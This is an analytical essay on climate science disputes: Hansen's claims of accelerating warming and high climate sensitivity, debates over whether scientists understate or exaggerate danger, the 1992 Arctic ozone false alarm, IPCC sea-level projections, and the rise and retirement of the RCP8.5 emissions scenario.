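In February 2025 Hansen's group published a paper arguing that global warming had accelerated. The global temperature had jumped by about 0.4 °C in 2023–24. Hansen and Kharecha attribute half of the jump to an El Niño, the warm phase of a natural cycle in the tropical Pacific, and half to extra sunlight absorbed by the Earth. They think the Earth absorbed more sunlight mainly because ships have emitted less sulphur since an international limit on sulphur in ship fuel took effect in 2020. Sulphur pollution forms tiny particles called aerosols, which help clouds to form and reflect sunlight, so reducing this pollution warms the planet.

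Hansen's group also made a claim with larger consequences, that the IPCC underestimates climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C. Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, put it at 4.5 °C, give or take 1 °C, and reject the IPCC's figure with more than 99% confidence.

Part of their argument is about the warming between 1970 and 2005. Greenhouse gases added about 0.45 watts per square metre of heating each decade, or roughly 1.6 in all. The IPCC's best estimate is that aerosol cooling hardly changed in those years, in which case a climate sensitivity of about 3 °C matches the observed warming. Hansen and Kharecha think the cooling grew by about 0.5 watts per square metre, because pollution spread to cleaner regions where it affects clouds more. The net heating would then have been about a third smaller,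 and the climate would have to be one and a half times as sensitive, or 4.5 °C, to produce the same warming.

Nobody measured the aerosol effect in those decades, so the temperature record alone cannot distinguish between the two. Hansen and Kharecha use the last ice age instead. An early reconstruction estimated that it was about 3.6 °C colder than the pre-industrial climate, but studies published in 2020 and 2021 found that it was about 7 °C colder at its peak. The ice sheets and lower greenhouse gas levels had a cooling effect of about 6 watts per square metre, while doubling carbon dioxide has a warming effect of about 4 watts per square metre. Scaling 7 °C by 4/6 gives about 4.7 °C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide.

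They also argue from clouds. A feedback is a change that warming causes and that adds to the warming, and their formula for the sensitivity is

1.2 °C / (1 − *g*),

where *g* measures the combined strength of the feedbacks. Water vapour and melting ice give *g* = 0.5 and a sensitivity of 2.4 °C. A weak cloud feedback of 0.1 raises this to 3 °C, and a strong one of 0.25 raises it to 4.8 °C. Satellites show that the Earth has absorbed about 1.7 watts per square metre more sunlight in recent years than in the first decade of this century. Hansen and Kharecha conclude that most of this must come from a strong cloud feedback, since melting sea ice and cleaner air explain only part of it. This is plausible, but 25 years of data may also include natural changes in clouds.

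The 99% figure allows for measurement errors but not for every way in which the method could be wrong. For example, the planet may have been less sensitive in the ice age than it is today. Hansen's own record is also a reason for caution. As recently as 2017, he put the sensitivity close to 3 °C and explained that his 1988 model had warmed too fast because its sensitivity was 4.2 °C. New ice-age studies have since given him good reason to change his mind. But a scientist who still prefers 3 °C holds a view that Hansen held a few years ago, which needs no special explanation such as reticence.

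### Has warming accelerated?

Rozsa (2025), in *A recent report finds climate change is accelerating faster than predicted*, collected replies from other climate scientists. Kevin Trenberth said that the greatest ocean warming was in the Southern Hemisphere, where aerosols could not have caused it. Hansen and Kharecha answered that the surface has warmed most between 30 and 50 degrees north, where ships' pollution had the largest effect, even if the larger southern oceans have gained more heat in total. Ken Caldeira warned against reading too much into a few years, as he said people had done when they took the slow warming of 1998 to 2012 for a "hiatus" in climate change.

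Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that much of what Hansen says "is simply wrong" and that the planet was warming at a steady rate, citing a 2024 study that found no detectable acceleration. Mann also called exaggeration "a pure gift to polluters and petrostates", particularly when Hansen used it to argue for artificially cooling the planet. The possibility that a claim will help polluters may be a reason to check it carefully before publishing it, but it is not evidence that the claim is false.

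A year later, Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf did find an acceleration. They estimated how much El Niño, volcanoes and the Sun had affected each year's temperature and removed those effects from the record. Three statistical tests on the adjusted record then showed that warming had sped up. In 2011 they had applied a similar method and found no acceleration. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the new result sound but notes that the acceleration is still not detectable in the unadjusted record, because natural variation hides it. Foster and Rahmstorf also did not allow for errors in their estimate of that variation.

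The 2024 study and the 2026 one are therefore compatible. The earlier one may have missed a real acceleration, a Type 2 error. Mann was right that the acceleration had not shown up clearly in the raw record, but this did not justify saying the rate was steady. In a comment on Lenssen's article, Foster wrote that nobody he knew still believed the old rate of just under 0.2 °C per decade. Recent estimates range from 0.24 to 0.30 °C per decade.

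So Hansen was probably right that warming had accelerated. This does little to confirm his explanation, because Foster and Rahmstorf did not look for a cause. Lenssen also found that climate models predict an increase in the warming rate from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C in 2013–2025, after he excluded those that warm unusually fast or slowly. Hansen and Kharecha object that the model results range so widely that the real world is bound to fall among them. They also say that the models showing acceleration do not use the IPCC's aerosol estimate. Both objections weaken the models as evidence against Hansen, but they do not establish a sensitivity of 4.5 °C.

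### The forecast for 2026

On 30 April 2026, Hansen's group predicted that the year would be warmer than 2024, the warmest on record, although 2026 had started cooler. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026) repeated the prediction on 12 June in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, and contrasted it with the 26.6% chance that the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather had given ten days earlier. They expected to finish the year riding "a thoroughbred" while Hausfather sat on "a fading old nag".

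The odds have moved toward Hansen since then. By 3 November, Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, gave 2026 a 67% chance of setting a record in the average of six temperature datasets. He thought a record was likely in NASA's data, which Hansen uses, but unlikely in the European dataset, ERA5. Three days later, the European Union's climate service still put the chance of 2026 tying or beating 2024 at 20%, according to *2026 'most likely' to be second-hottest year on record* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). November then turned out to be 2.05 °C warmer than pre-industrial times in ERA5, beating the previous record for any month by 0.27 °C. *The first month above 2C* (Hausfather, 2026) now describes 2026 and 2024 as "neck and neck" even in ERA5.

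Hansen's group will therefore probably be right, at least in the dataset they chose. They gave no probability, but if their forecast meant 95%, a record year would be about 3.6 times as likely under it as under Hausfather's June odds. Someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally should then respond to a record year by moving to about 78% in favour of Hansen's.

That supports the forecast more than the high climate sensitivity behind it. In June, Hansen's group expected a strong El Niño but warned that it might fade early. Instead it became the strongest on record. Hausfather calculates that November was 0.59 °C above the long-term trend, compared with 0.45 °C at the peak of the 2015–16 El Niño. With advance knowledge of this El Niño's strength, a forecaster who assumed a sensitivity of 3 °C would also have thought a record year likely. In *Super-Duper El Nino and the Bigger Problem*,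 Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026) think that human activity probably strengthened the El Niño. If so, it is even harder to separate the two causes.

Scripps News' *'Crazy' November record heat was so far above normal* (2026) reported that many climate models had not projected a month as warm as November for another seven or eight years. An average of many model runs smooths out El Niños, so a single month in a record El Niño should be well above it. The November record therefore doesn't prove that scientists had understated the danger.

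### Telling reticence from honest disagreement

Colleagues who do not publicly support a warning may agree with it privately, or they may think it wrong. Hansen's theory can explain silence too easily, because a scientist who suspects reticence can count every silent colleague as a supporter. Hansen has sometimes avoided this assumption. In 2017, when he considered why other scientists had mostly ignored *Ice Melt*, he wrote that he was "not convinced" that reticence was the whole story, since recognised experts had probably looked at all the evidence.

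The most direct test of Hansen's charge is to compare what scientists say anonymously with what they say under their own names. By that test, the remarks from Amherst in 1989 support him, although they come from only two people. The evidence about sea level in 2007 is weaker, because Hansen does not quote the worried emails and Alley openly gave a reason for holding back. Scientists who think they cannot yet estimate a number are being candid when they refuse to give one, as long as they also say that the danger may be large.

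Hausfather disagreed with Hansen about 2026 but has been willing to say alarming things about other matters. In September he and the journalist David Wallace-Wells published an opinion article in the *New York Times* about the risk of extreme warming. In a post about the article, *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk*, Hausfather (2026) wrote that present policies would lead to about 2.9 °C of warming by 2100 but that the world could end up at 4 °C. He also raised his odds for 2026 as the evidence changed, and in August *The Climate Brink*, the newsletter he writes for, ran a piece that Skeptical Science reposted as *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026*. His dispute with Hansen therefore looks like honest disagreement rather than reticence.

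The treatment of *Ice Melt* is harder to judge. According to Hansen and Kharecha, an Associated Press reporter asked six climate experts about the paper, and five told him not to write about it. The five may have sincerely believed the paper was wrong, in which case they were not hiding their beliefs. But readers lost the chance to hear the claim alongside the objections, and one of the six experts evidently disagreed with the others.

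Outsiders can also look at the errors in published estimates. If scientists often hold back, their estimates of danger should turn out too low more often than too high. Independent honest mistakes should fall on both sides. But scientists can share an honest mistake. If every ice-sheet model lacks the same fast process, the estimates will all be too low even though nobody has held back.

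## Why climate assessments may lean toward understatement

Brysse and colleagues started from a few published comparisons in which IPCC projections had mostly turned out about right or too low, and asked why so few had turned out too high. They proposed that scientists, who value restraint, dispassion and self-control, may demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". It could lead honest scientists to err mostly on the low side, even when their models do not all lack the same process.

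### A higher bar for dramatic conclusions

Hansen wrote that scientists like to stay in a "comfort zone" where they need not worry about being slightly wrong. Brysse and colleagues object that someone who fears being wrong should worry about underestimating as much as overestimating. The economist Ross Garnaut, who reviewed climate policy for Australia, suggested in 2011 that scientists dislike straying far from the average view of their colleagues. That would pull both high and low estimates toward the average, so it does not explain errors in one direction either.

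Suppose five equally good studies estimate some harm at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units, for an average of 30. If each team moves its estimate halfway toward 30, as Garnaut's idea suggests, the range shrinks to between 20 and 40 but the average stays the same. If reviewers instead give half weight to the two studies above 30, because they find those results harder to believe, the average falls to about 26, even though nobody has hidden or changed a result.

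The two earlier explanations can predict understatement too. Hansen also thought that scientists fear a false alarm more than a missed danger because the embarrassment comes sooner, and Brysse and colleagues accept this idea. Garnaut's explanation predicts understatement if the accepted average is out of date. When new evidence keeps making a danger look worse, scientists who stay close to the old average will keep underestimating it.

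Climate sensitivity may be an example of understatement. In 2005 researchers ran simplified climate models many times and found a nearly 5% probability that it exceeds 8 °C. In its 2007 report, the IPCC did little to explore what this would mean. It may have disliked such a dramatic number, stayed close to the familiar 3 °C, or had reasonable doubts about simplified models.

### The Arctic ozone hole that did not open

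NASA's false alarm of 1992 shows what can happen to scientists who make a dramatic announcement. Researchers found high levels of chlorine monoxide while the agency's second Airborne Arctic Stratospheric Expedition was still under way. They were so disturbed by the results that they went public a month earlier than planned, according to Time's *The Ozone Vanishes and Not Just Over the South Pole*. The magazine reported that ozone over the northernmost parts of the United States, Canada, Europe and Russia might temporarily fall by as much as 40%, compared with 50% over Antarctica. It added that if no hole opened in 1992, one could easily open a year or two later.

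According to the activist newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, Canada's environment agency reacted within days of the press conference on 3 February by advising parents to keep children indoors all spring. Within a week it had changed the advice to "normal prudence". By 7 February the Senate had backed faster protection of the ozone layer, and by 13 February President George H. W. Bush had ordered an end to the manufacture of ozone-destroying chemicals by 1996, according to press reports listed in NASA's (2023) history of its ozone research.

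Levi (1992) wrote in *Arctic Measurements Indicate the Chilly Prospect of Ozone Depletion* that the Arctic then warmed "just in time". The newsletter gives the final ozone loss as about 10%, compared with the 30% NASA had thought possible over Toronto and Boston. NASA called the loss "quite significant" but did not call it a hole.

When NASA reported this at the end of April, the *Washington Times* accused some of the agency's staff of creating a panic out of "ideological environmentalism" and hoped that fewer people would listen next time. The *Wall Street Journal* called the affair another blow to NASA's credibility. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) alleged that NASA had timed the announcement to help its budget request for climate research, and quoted Melvyn Shapiro, a meteorologist at another government agency, as saying "This is about money." The attacks continued the following year,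 when *The ozone backlash*, an article in *Science*, described magazine and newspaper pieces that dismissed ozone depletion itself.

An unnamed NASA spokesman said the agency would not put out another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues point out that a complete story may come too late to be useful as a warning. They also know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

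The episode is good evidence that a false alarm can harm scientists. It is weaker evidence that they lower their estimates as a result, because the spokesman was talking about press releases. The researchers had also published preliminary results early because the results were alarming, which does not fit well with a strong dislike of drama. Shapiro was guessing at motives, but his remark also suggests an opposite incentive, since an agency that wants money for research may gain from an alarming result.

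### Four options for the West Antarctic ice

The IPCC's 2001 report treated the West Antarctic ice sheet as stable until 2100 and gave a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it might shrink after that. While the IPCC was preparing its 2007 report, new observations showed that parts of the ice sheet were changing much faster than the models had simulated. Some experts thought this was a temporary fluctuation, but many others began to reconsider. Ice loss there could raise sea level by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia.

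According to Brysse and colleagues, the authors had at least four options:

1. They could use the existing ice-sheet models and explain their defects.
2. They could make rough estimates by several simpler methods and publish them all, with a discussion of how far to trust each one.
3. They could leave out future changes in ice-sheet dynamics and present the resulting sea-level figures as a probable minimum.
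4. They could leave out those changes and assume that the ice sheets would go on losing ice through faster flow at about the recent rate.

They chose the fourth option. They added up the expansion of seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers and the surface of the ice sheets, then made a small allowance for the ice flow already observed. This gave the range of 18 to 59 centimetres. They also wrote that there was no consensus on Antarctica's long-term future.

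Several of them, including Richard Alley, later told interviewers that this was the best judgement they could make with the information they had. The research behind the second option was just emerging and had not yet gone through peer review. Hansen himself quotes the journalist Richard Kerr's report that new findings supporting the IPCC's caution had appeared "almost immediately". Brysse and colleagues think it equally plausible that the authors were too cautious, but accept that it is too early to know whether the estimate was too low.

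O’Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) examined the decision more closely in *The rapid disintegration of projections*. The authors they interviewed agreed that the new data were the main reason for it, and never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. But the way the IPCC had chosen and organised its writing teams made it harder to settle on a range. Disagreement alone did not oblige anyone to leave the number out, since other IPCC teams had published numbers despite it. The authors who dealt with climate sensitivity showed the whole spread of estimates with their probabilities, and the working group on impacts gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level.

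Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, quotes the study at length and sees no "shenanigans" by the scientists. Curry thought that the 2001 report had been overconfident and that the 2007 authors should have explained what had changed. Although a frequent critic of the IPCC, Curry wanted it to publish more of the alarming possibilities in this case, by including every plausible scenario, even rough calculations, with a judgement of how likely each one was.

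Brysse and colleagues describe the chosen option as inherently less alarming than the alternatives. It was probably less alarming than the second option, since individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres. The comparison with the first is doubtful, because the existing models had simulated slower changes than those observed and might have given an equally low range. The third would have presented much the same numbers as a probable minimum, so readers would have known which way the error was likely to go. The absence of that label is the best evidence here of needless understatement, although experts who thought the faster flow was temporary could reasonably have objected to it.

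Michael Oppenheimer, one of the four who proposed the hypothesis, had a stake in the choice of example because he had already criticised the IPCC's decision in print in 2007.

In 2009, a group of climate scientists reported that every IPCC projection had also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. Permafrost holds an estimated 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere. Leaving these gases out made the projections too low, but modellers often omit a process simply because they do not know how to calculate it.

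### What scientists told the interviewers

Brysse interviewed ozone scientists and assessment authors between 2008 and 2011, while O'Reilly interviewed scientists who studied the West Antarctic ice. Two ozone researchers made the strongest statements. Jonathan Shanklin said that scientists' own best guesses were often worse than the IPCC's. He attributed this to a "crying wolf principle", meaning that if scientists raise the alarm too often, people stop believing them and "the sky does fall in". Neil Harris, who contributed to the IPCC's second and third reports, said each report had given too little emphasis to the more extreme possibilities.

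Harris thought part of the reason was the treatment of Ben Santer. Santer was a lead author of the chapter in the 1995 report that attributed global warming to human activity, and the fossil fuel industry "absolutely vilified" him. Harris thought this had made the scientists who wrote later reports more careful about what they said.

Both men knew scientific assessments well, but they were giving their impressions of what many other people thought. Harris's charge is also hard to check without knowing how much emphasis the extreme possibilities deserved. Brysse and colleagues quote the two at length but do not say how many other interviewees agreed. And if Shanklin is right, scientists knowingly published something milder than they believed, which fits Hansen's charge of reticence better than the idea that scientists sincerely hold dramatic conclusions to a higher standard.

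### Attacks from one side

Santer's experience suggests that critics outside science could affect its conclusions. Freudenburg and Muselli (2010), in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*, explain how this could happen even if no scientist gives in to pressure. Industries and the think tanks they fund attack findings that suggest a serious danger and praise reassuring ones. Scientists who want to be fair then consider both kinds, but the reassuring findings have had less scrutiny, so more of their mistakes survive and the consensus shifts toward them.

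Freudenburg and Muselli took the idea from the historian Paul Hirt's work on logging in America's national forests. The timber industry and the Forest Service supported research that found high logging rates sustainable, and the industry hired skilled experts to challenge anything that suggested logging less. The rates accepted as sustainable were more than twice what later research could justify. Hirt stressed that the scientists may have believed they were making the best possible estimates.

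Freudenburg and Muselli tested the idea on climate change by examining reports of new findings in four leading American newspapers, using articles from the hottest and coldest months of 1998–2002 and 2008. Earlier research had found that these newspapers exaggerated scientific disagreement about global warming, so they expected the coverage, if anything, to favour findings that challenged the consensus.

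| What the new finding suggested about climate change | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than scientists had thought | 117 | 85% |
| About as bad as they had thought | 15 | 11% |
| Not as bad as they had thought | 5 | 4% |

The ratio of 117 to 5 comes from what editors chose to print, and "worse than thought" makes a better headline than "about as expected" and probably a better one than "not so bad". The earlier bias also appeared mainly in political stories, where reporters quoted an opponent for balance. Freudenburg and Muselli explain that many of the articles about new findings were by specialist science reporters, who had different habits, so the earlier bias may not have carried over. They call their study an initial test. Even a perfect sample would show only that the consensus had been too mild, not that one-sided attacks were the cause.

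Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Seepage* (2015) that such attacks can influence even scientists who know them to be wrong. Lewandowsky's summary for Shaping Tomorrow's World describes three ways this could happen. Scientists who know they are stereotyped as alarmists may play down a danger to avoid fitting the stereotype. They may hear a minority view so often that they mistake it for the majority's and keep quiet. They may also think that propaganda works only on other people, and so miss its effect on themselves.

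Their example was the slower surface warming after 1998, which critics called a "pause". Lewandowsky and his co-authors examined more than 40 studies of it, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*. Scientists had paid far less attention to the unusually fast warming of the 15 years to 2007. Before the "pause", they had not regarded a slow decade as a puzzle, because they knew natural variation could hide the trend for a while.

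Richard Betts of the UK Met Office disagreed. He pointed out that governments had become more interested in forecasts for the next decade, which gave scientists a good reason to study short-term changes. He also doubted that any climate scientist had taken the slowdown as a challenge to the basic theory. Lewandowsky answered these objections in *Voices from the climate community on “seepage”*. On the second, he quoted a paper that described the slowdown as "challenging the prevailing view that anthropogenic forcing causes climate warming".

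Lewandowsky's quotation shows that some scientists had used their critics' language. But all the studies concluded that greenhouse warming was continuing, so they are poor evidence that scientists had lowered their estimates. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist in Texas, gave more direct support. Speaking only for himself, he told Lewandowsky that attacks on his public statements probably made him "water down what I say".

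Brysse and colleagues accept that outside attacks may contribute but doubt they are the main cause. The worst attacks were in the United States, while IPCC authors come from all over the world. The pattern also began before the 2009 theft of British climate scientists' emails, which led to a new wave of criticism. Some scientists also react to pressure by becoming more outspoken.

### Reputation, consensus and the dinosaurs

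Scientists' concern for their reputation among colleagues may have a similar effect. A forecast of enormous ozone loss or several metres of sea-level rise provokes strong feelings, and scientists are wary of colleagues who seem emotional. Brysse and colleagues suggest that women may be penalized more for sounding dramatic and may therefore be more reluctant to speak, though they leave this as a question for future research.

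They also suspect that groups avoid drama more than individuals do, because everyone in a group has to agree on the text. Oppenheimer, Oreskes, Brysse, O'Reilly and three other scholars developed this point in *Discerning Experts* (2019), a study of assessments of acid rain, ozone loss and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They found that assessment authors wanted to present a unanimous view, partly for fear that politicians would treat open disagreement as ignorance. A report may therefore leave out an extreme possibility that only some of its authors accept.

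Seeking agreement can lower a group's estimate even if the group drops unusually low figures as readily as unusually high ones. This happens when the high estimates are further from the middle than the low ones, as they often are for sea level. Suppose five experts expect a rise of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 2 metres. Their average is 0.8 metres. If the group drops the lowest and highest figures, the average falls by more than a quarter, to 0.57 metres, even though nobody objected to the highest figure for being dramatic.

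Geologists have their own reason to distrust catastrophes. In the nineteenth century Charles Lyell persuaded most of them to explain the Earth's history by slow, familiar processes. Explanations that relied on sudden disasters came to seem unscientific, partly because people associated such disasters with miracles. When other scientists proposed in 1980 that a giant meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, many geologists and palaeontologists resisted. One opponent, Anthony Hallam, found it "intuitively more satisfying" to look for familiar causes. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that his colleagues preferred the least astonishing explanation that fitted the data.

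No industry had a financial stake in the debate over a meteorite that fell 66 million years ago, so the debate suggests that scientists can resist a dramatic idea without outside pressure. But the idea was also new, and Russell's remark about astonishment applies to both qualities. Scientists might have been just as slow to accept a surprising theory about something harmless. Hallam also argued, reasonably, that independent evidence for events in outer space was much harder to find. And Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that physicists and chemists, who do much of the work on climate, do not share the geologists' history.

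Researchers could test whether reviewers resist drama or just novelty by sending them pairs of papers with equally good data and equally surprising results, one alarming and one reassuring. Consistently harsher reviews of the alarming papers would be direct evidence for the hypothesis. If reviewers treated both kinds alike, ordinary scientific conservatism would be the better explanation.

### Few cases and rival explanations

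Brysse and colleagues say the projections they considered are a small part of those climate scientists have made. They chose these projections after the results were known and then devised an explanation, so the same cases cannot also test that explanation. Two of the main reviews they relied on used much of the same data. Three independent errors would all be underestimates by chance one time in eight. Errors in ocean warming, ice loss and sea level are not independent, because warmer water and melting land ice both raise the sea.

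They also admit that each case could have several causes. The climate may respond nonlinearly, changing faster as the pressure on it grows, so projections may lag behind. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, erred in the other direction by predicting too much warming.

Another difficulty is that many different outcomes can be counted as evidence for the hypothesis. A low estimate supports it, and Brysse and colleagues suggest that refusing to give any estimate may be "the ultimate version of under-prediction". They even use NASA's false alarm as an example, because of the reaction to it. An article in Scientific American similarly suggested that scientists may have underestimated Arctic warming because of an unconscious wish to play things down. It also noted that the scientists may have used different periods or definitions of the Arctic, which would explain the discrepancy without any such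 wish.

### Do IPCC summaries play things down?

The idea remains popular, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?* (2025) cites the 2013 paper. But a large study of IPCC documents has since found a tendency in the other direction. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) compared the Technical Summary of each IPCC assessment since 1990 with the shorter Summary for Policymakers, which scientists and governments produce from it, and then compared the shorter summaries with newspaper coverage. The study used large language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims.

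The policymakers' summaries leaned toward the more severe end of the technical evidence, and newspapers leaned further the same way, though both stayed within the ranges the IPCC accepted. The difference came mainly from writers emphasising the larger effects within a range. They less often left out expressions of uncertainty, and seldom singled out the worst emissions scenario. The finding about newspapers also weakens Freudenburg and Muselli's test, which relied on newspapers to show the direction of new research.

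In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke reports that three language models scored each pair from −2 to +2, and all three found a shift in the same direction. The average shift in the policymakers' summaries was between 4% and 13% of the maximum. The upper figure, for the 2007 report, is about a quarter of a point, equivalent to one claim in four moving up by a single step while the rest stayed the same.

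Pielke, a political scientist who has long criticised the IPCC, goes too far when he says this "comprehensively refutes" the claim that climate scientists underplay their findings. Galiani and colleagues compared documents with each other, which doesn't show whether the technical evidence was itself too mild. Scientists could apply too strict a standard to alarming research and then stress the upper end of the range that remains.

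The study is evidence against the idea that caution grows as more people have to agree. Governments approve the policymakers' summary line by line, yet it is more severe than the technical document it summarizes. The difference was largest in the 2007 assessment, which left out future changes in ice-sheet dynamics. A summary could therefore highlight the top of the sea-level range, 59 centimetres, even though the range excluded the rapid ice loss that Hansen feared.

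## The charge that climate research exaggerated, and the case of RCP8.5

People who accuse climate scientists of exaggeration have often relied on the shortened Schneider quotation, which is poor evidence, or on the claim that climate models overestimate the rate of warming, which measurements can test. They have a better case against the emissions scenarios that researchers use in those models.

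To project climate damage in 2100, researchers assume a path of emissions, then calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air, how much the planet warms, and what the warming does to crops, coasts or health. If the assumed emissions are far too high, the projected damage will be too large, even if the climate models are right and the researchers are honest. Critics say this happened in much of the research on climate impacts, which used an extreme scenario, RCP8.5, and presented the results as what would happen if governments did nothing. The Trump administration's 2025 report on climate science said that this practice had "created a bias towards alarm", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Scientists now say this worst-case climate scenario is ‘implausible.’* (2026).

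### Twelve billion people and a return to coal

Gavin Schmidt, who directs the NASA institute that Hansen once led, recalls in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that in 2007 the IPCC wanted new scenarios spanning the range in the published literature. To let climate modellers start work quickly, researchers who model energy and the economy chose four "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs, and left the detailed accounts of society until later. The number in each name is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre, and 8.5 was the highest.

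RCP8.5 describes a world with no climate policy and 12 billion people by 2100, in which energy efficiency improves at about half its historical rate. Oil becomes scarce, so people burn far more coal and turn some of it into liquid fuel, and carbon dioxide emissions triple. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) describes a fivefold rise in coal use. Other accounts give eightfold or almost tenfold, probably in part because they start from different years. In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate for this scenario was 4.3 °C of warming by the last two decades of the century.

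RCP8.5's developers picked a scenario near the top of the published range. When it came out in 2011, about nine in ten published scenarios without climate policy had lower emissions. That share is not a probability, because the published scenarios were not a random sample of possible futures. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that RCP8.5 did not seem absurd at the time because global emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%, while clean energy was still expensive in most countries.

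### How the worst case became "business as usual"

"Business as usual" can mean a world without climate policy, or what will probably happen if people carry on as they are. RCP8.5 fits the first meaning, as do many milder scenarios, but most readers would assume the second.

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) report in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* that energy modellers tend to prefer the term "reference case", but climate modellers and others who used their scenarios often said "business as usual". Hausfather and colleagues blame a breakdown in communication between the two groups, but that is only part of the explanation, because RCP8.5's own developers had called it a business-as-usual case in 2011. Some senior scientists later defended the label. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, quotes Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt,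 the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who wrote in 2021 that the label "remains 100% accurate". They used it to mean a world with no climate policies, but many countries had such policies by then, so a world without any was no longer usual.

Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" made a considerable difference to the numbers. Hausfather and colleagues calculate that the average scenario without climate policy leads to about 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, roughly 1 °C less than RCP8.5. Suppose that harvests fall by 5% for every degree of warming (an invented figure). They would then fall by 22.5% under RCP8.5, with about 4.5 °C of warming, by 17.5% under the average no-policy scenario, and by 14% under present policies, with about 2.8 °C. A researcher could correctly report the loss per degree in all three cases, but would overstate the danger by announcing that business as usual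 will cut harvests by 22.5%, however good the crop model is.

People who apply the cost-loss rule can use research on RCP8.5 to see how large a loss might be, but calling the scenario "business as usual" misleads them about how likely it is.

### The criticism from 2017 to 2020

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi of the University of British Columbia asked why energy modellers expected so much coal. They examined 200 scenarios without climate policy, from 14 models, that the IPCC had used in its fifth assessment. The world produced about 150 exajoules of energy from coal in 2016. In the median scenario, coal supplied 500 exajoules a year by 2100, and even at the 20th percentile it supplied 360.

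Ritchie and Dowlatabadi traced this to a 1997 theory that mining companies learn as they dig, so they can gradually afford to extract poorer deposits. If the learning continues for decades, nearly all the coal in the ground becomes usable. Nobody had tested the theory against real mines. Estimates of oil and gas did not extend as far into the future, so when these fuels ran short in a model, coal replaced them. Forecasters had overestimated future coal use in much the same way since the 1970s. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi concluded that RCP8.5 was "exceptionally unlikely" and should not be a priority for research or a benchmark for policy. They acknowledged that modellers might find another route to the same level of heating.

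Hausfather and Peters brought the argument to a much wider audience in *Nature* in 2020. They asked researchers to stop presenting the worst-case scenario as the most likely outcome, and wrote that this scenario was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. They added that the case for cutting emissions "does not depend on having a 5C counterpoint".

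Other climate scientists were unenthusiastic. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, pointed out that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied on an earlier piece by Hausfather. Schmidt, writing on the blog RealClimate (2020), was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not find the point very substantive. He suggested rating it by how much published papers would have to change, from a sentence or two to a complete rewrite. A paper on how the atmosphere responds to a given amount of carbon dioxide would need only a sentence changed, while one on the damage expected by 2100 might need new calculations.

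Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario itself. According to a summary by the research platform TABLE, they found that RCP8.5 came closest of the four RCPs to total emissions between 2005 and 2020, and that it matched current and announced policies well up to 2050. But the total includes the years of rapid growth at the start, so it can stay close to RCP8.5 for some time after yearly emissions have levelled off. McSweeney and colleagues write that emissions over the past decade have followed the much lower RCP4.5 more closely. The policy comparison also stops at 2050, before most of the emissions in RCP8.5 occur.

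### Was it ever plausible?

Pielke thinks even the critics at *Nature* were too generous. In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, he imagines a father whose son grows from five feet to six between the ages of 12 and 16. The father calculates that the boy will be nine feet tall at 28, makes sure he eats well, and takes the credit when he stops at six feet two. Pielke argues that when a forecast fails because it was never plausible, nobody deserves credit for preventing what it predicted.

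Solar power is his best example. To include so much coal, the developers had to assume that the price of solar panels, which had been falling for about fifty years, would fall more slowly than before. A scenario in which the trend continued would have included less coal.

He is less convincing when he says that a scenario needing five times the proven coal reserves is implausible "by any standard". Proven reserves are the deposits that companies can extract at today's prices with today's technology, so they can grow. The highest of the new scenarios also needs more fossil fuel than total reserves, as Pielke notes. Coal use had grown by nearly half in the decade before 2011, so it was reasonable then to include rapid growth in a worst case, but much harder to justify ninety years of it.

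The dispute is also partly about the word "plausible". Suppose the chance of such emissions was 5% in 2011 and is 0.5% now. Someone who calls anything above 1% plausible will say the scenario became implausible, while someone who sets the limit at 10% will say it always was. Chris Smith, one of the developers of the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010. His co-author Detlef van Vuuren said it had never been likely. Both can be true, but only van Vuuren's statement matters for the charge that researchers misused the scenario. If the outcome was never likely, it was wrong to present it as the expected one even in 2011.

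### The scenarios of 2026

Every six or seven years, climate modelling centres around the world run a shared set of scenarios as part of a project called CMIP. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published seven new scenarios for the latest round in April 2026, in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, which succeeded RCP8.5 in 2017, "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. They call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and give no probabilities for any scenario.

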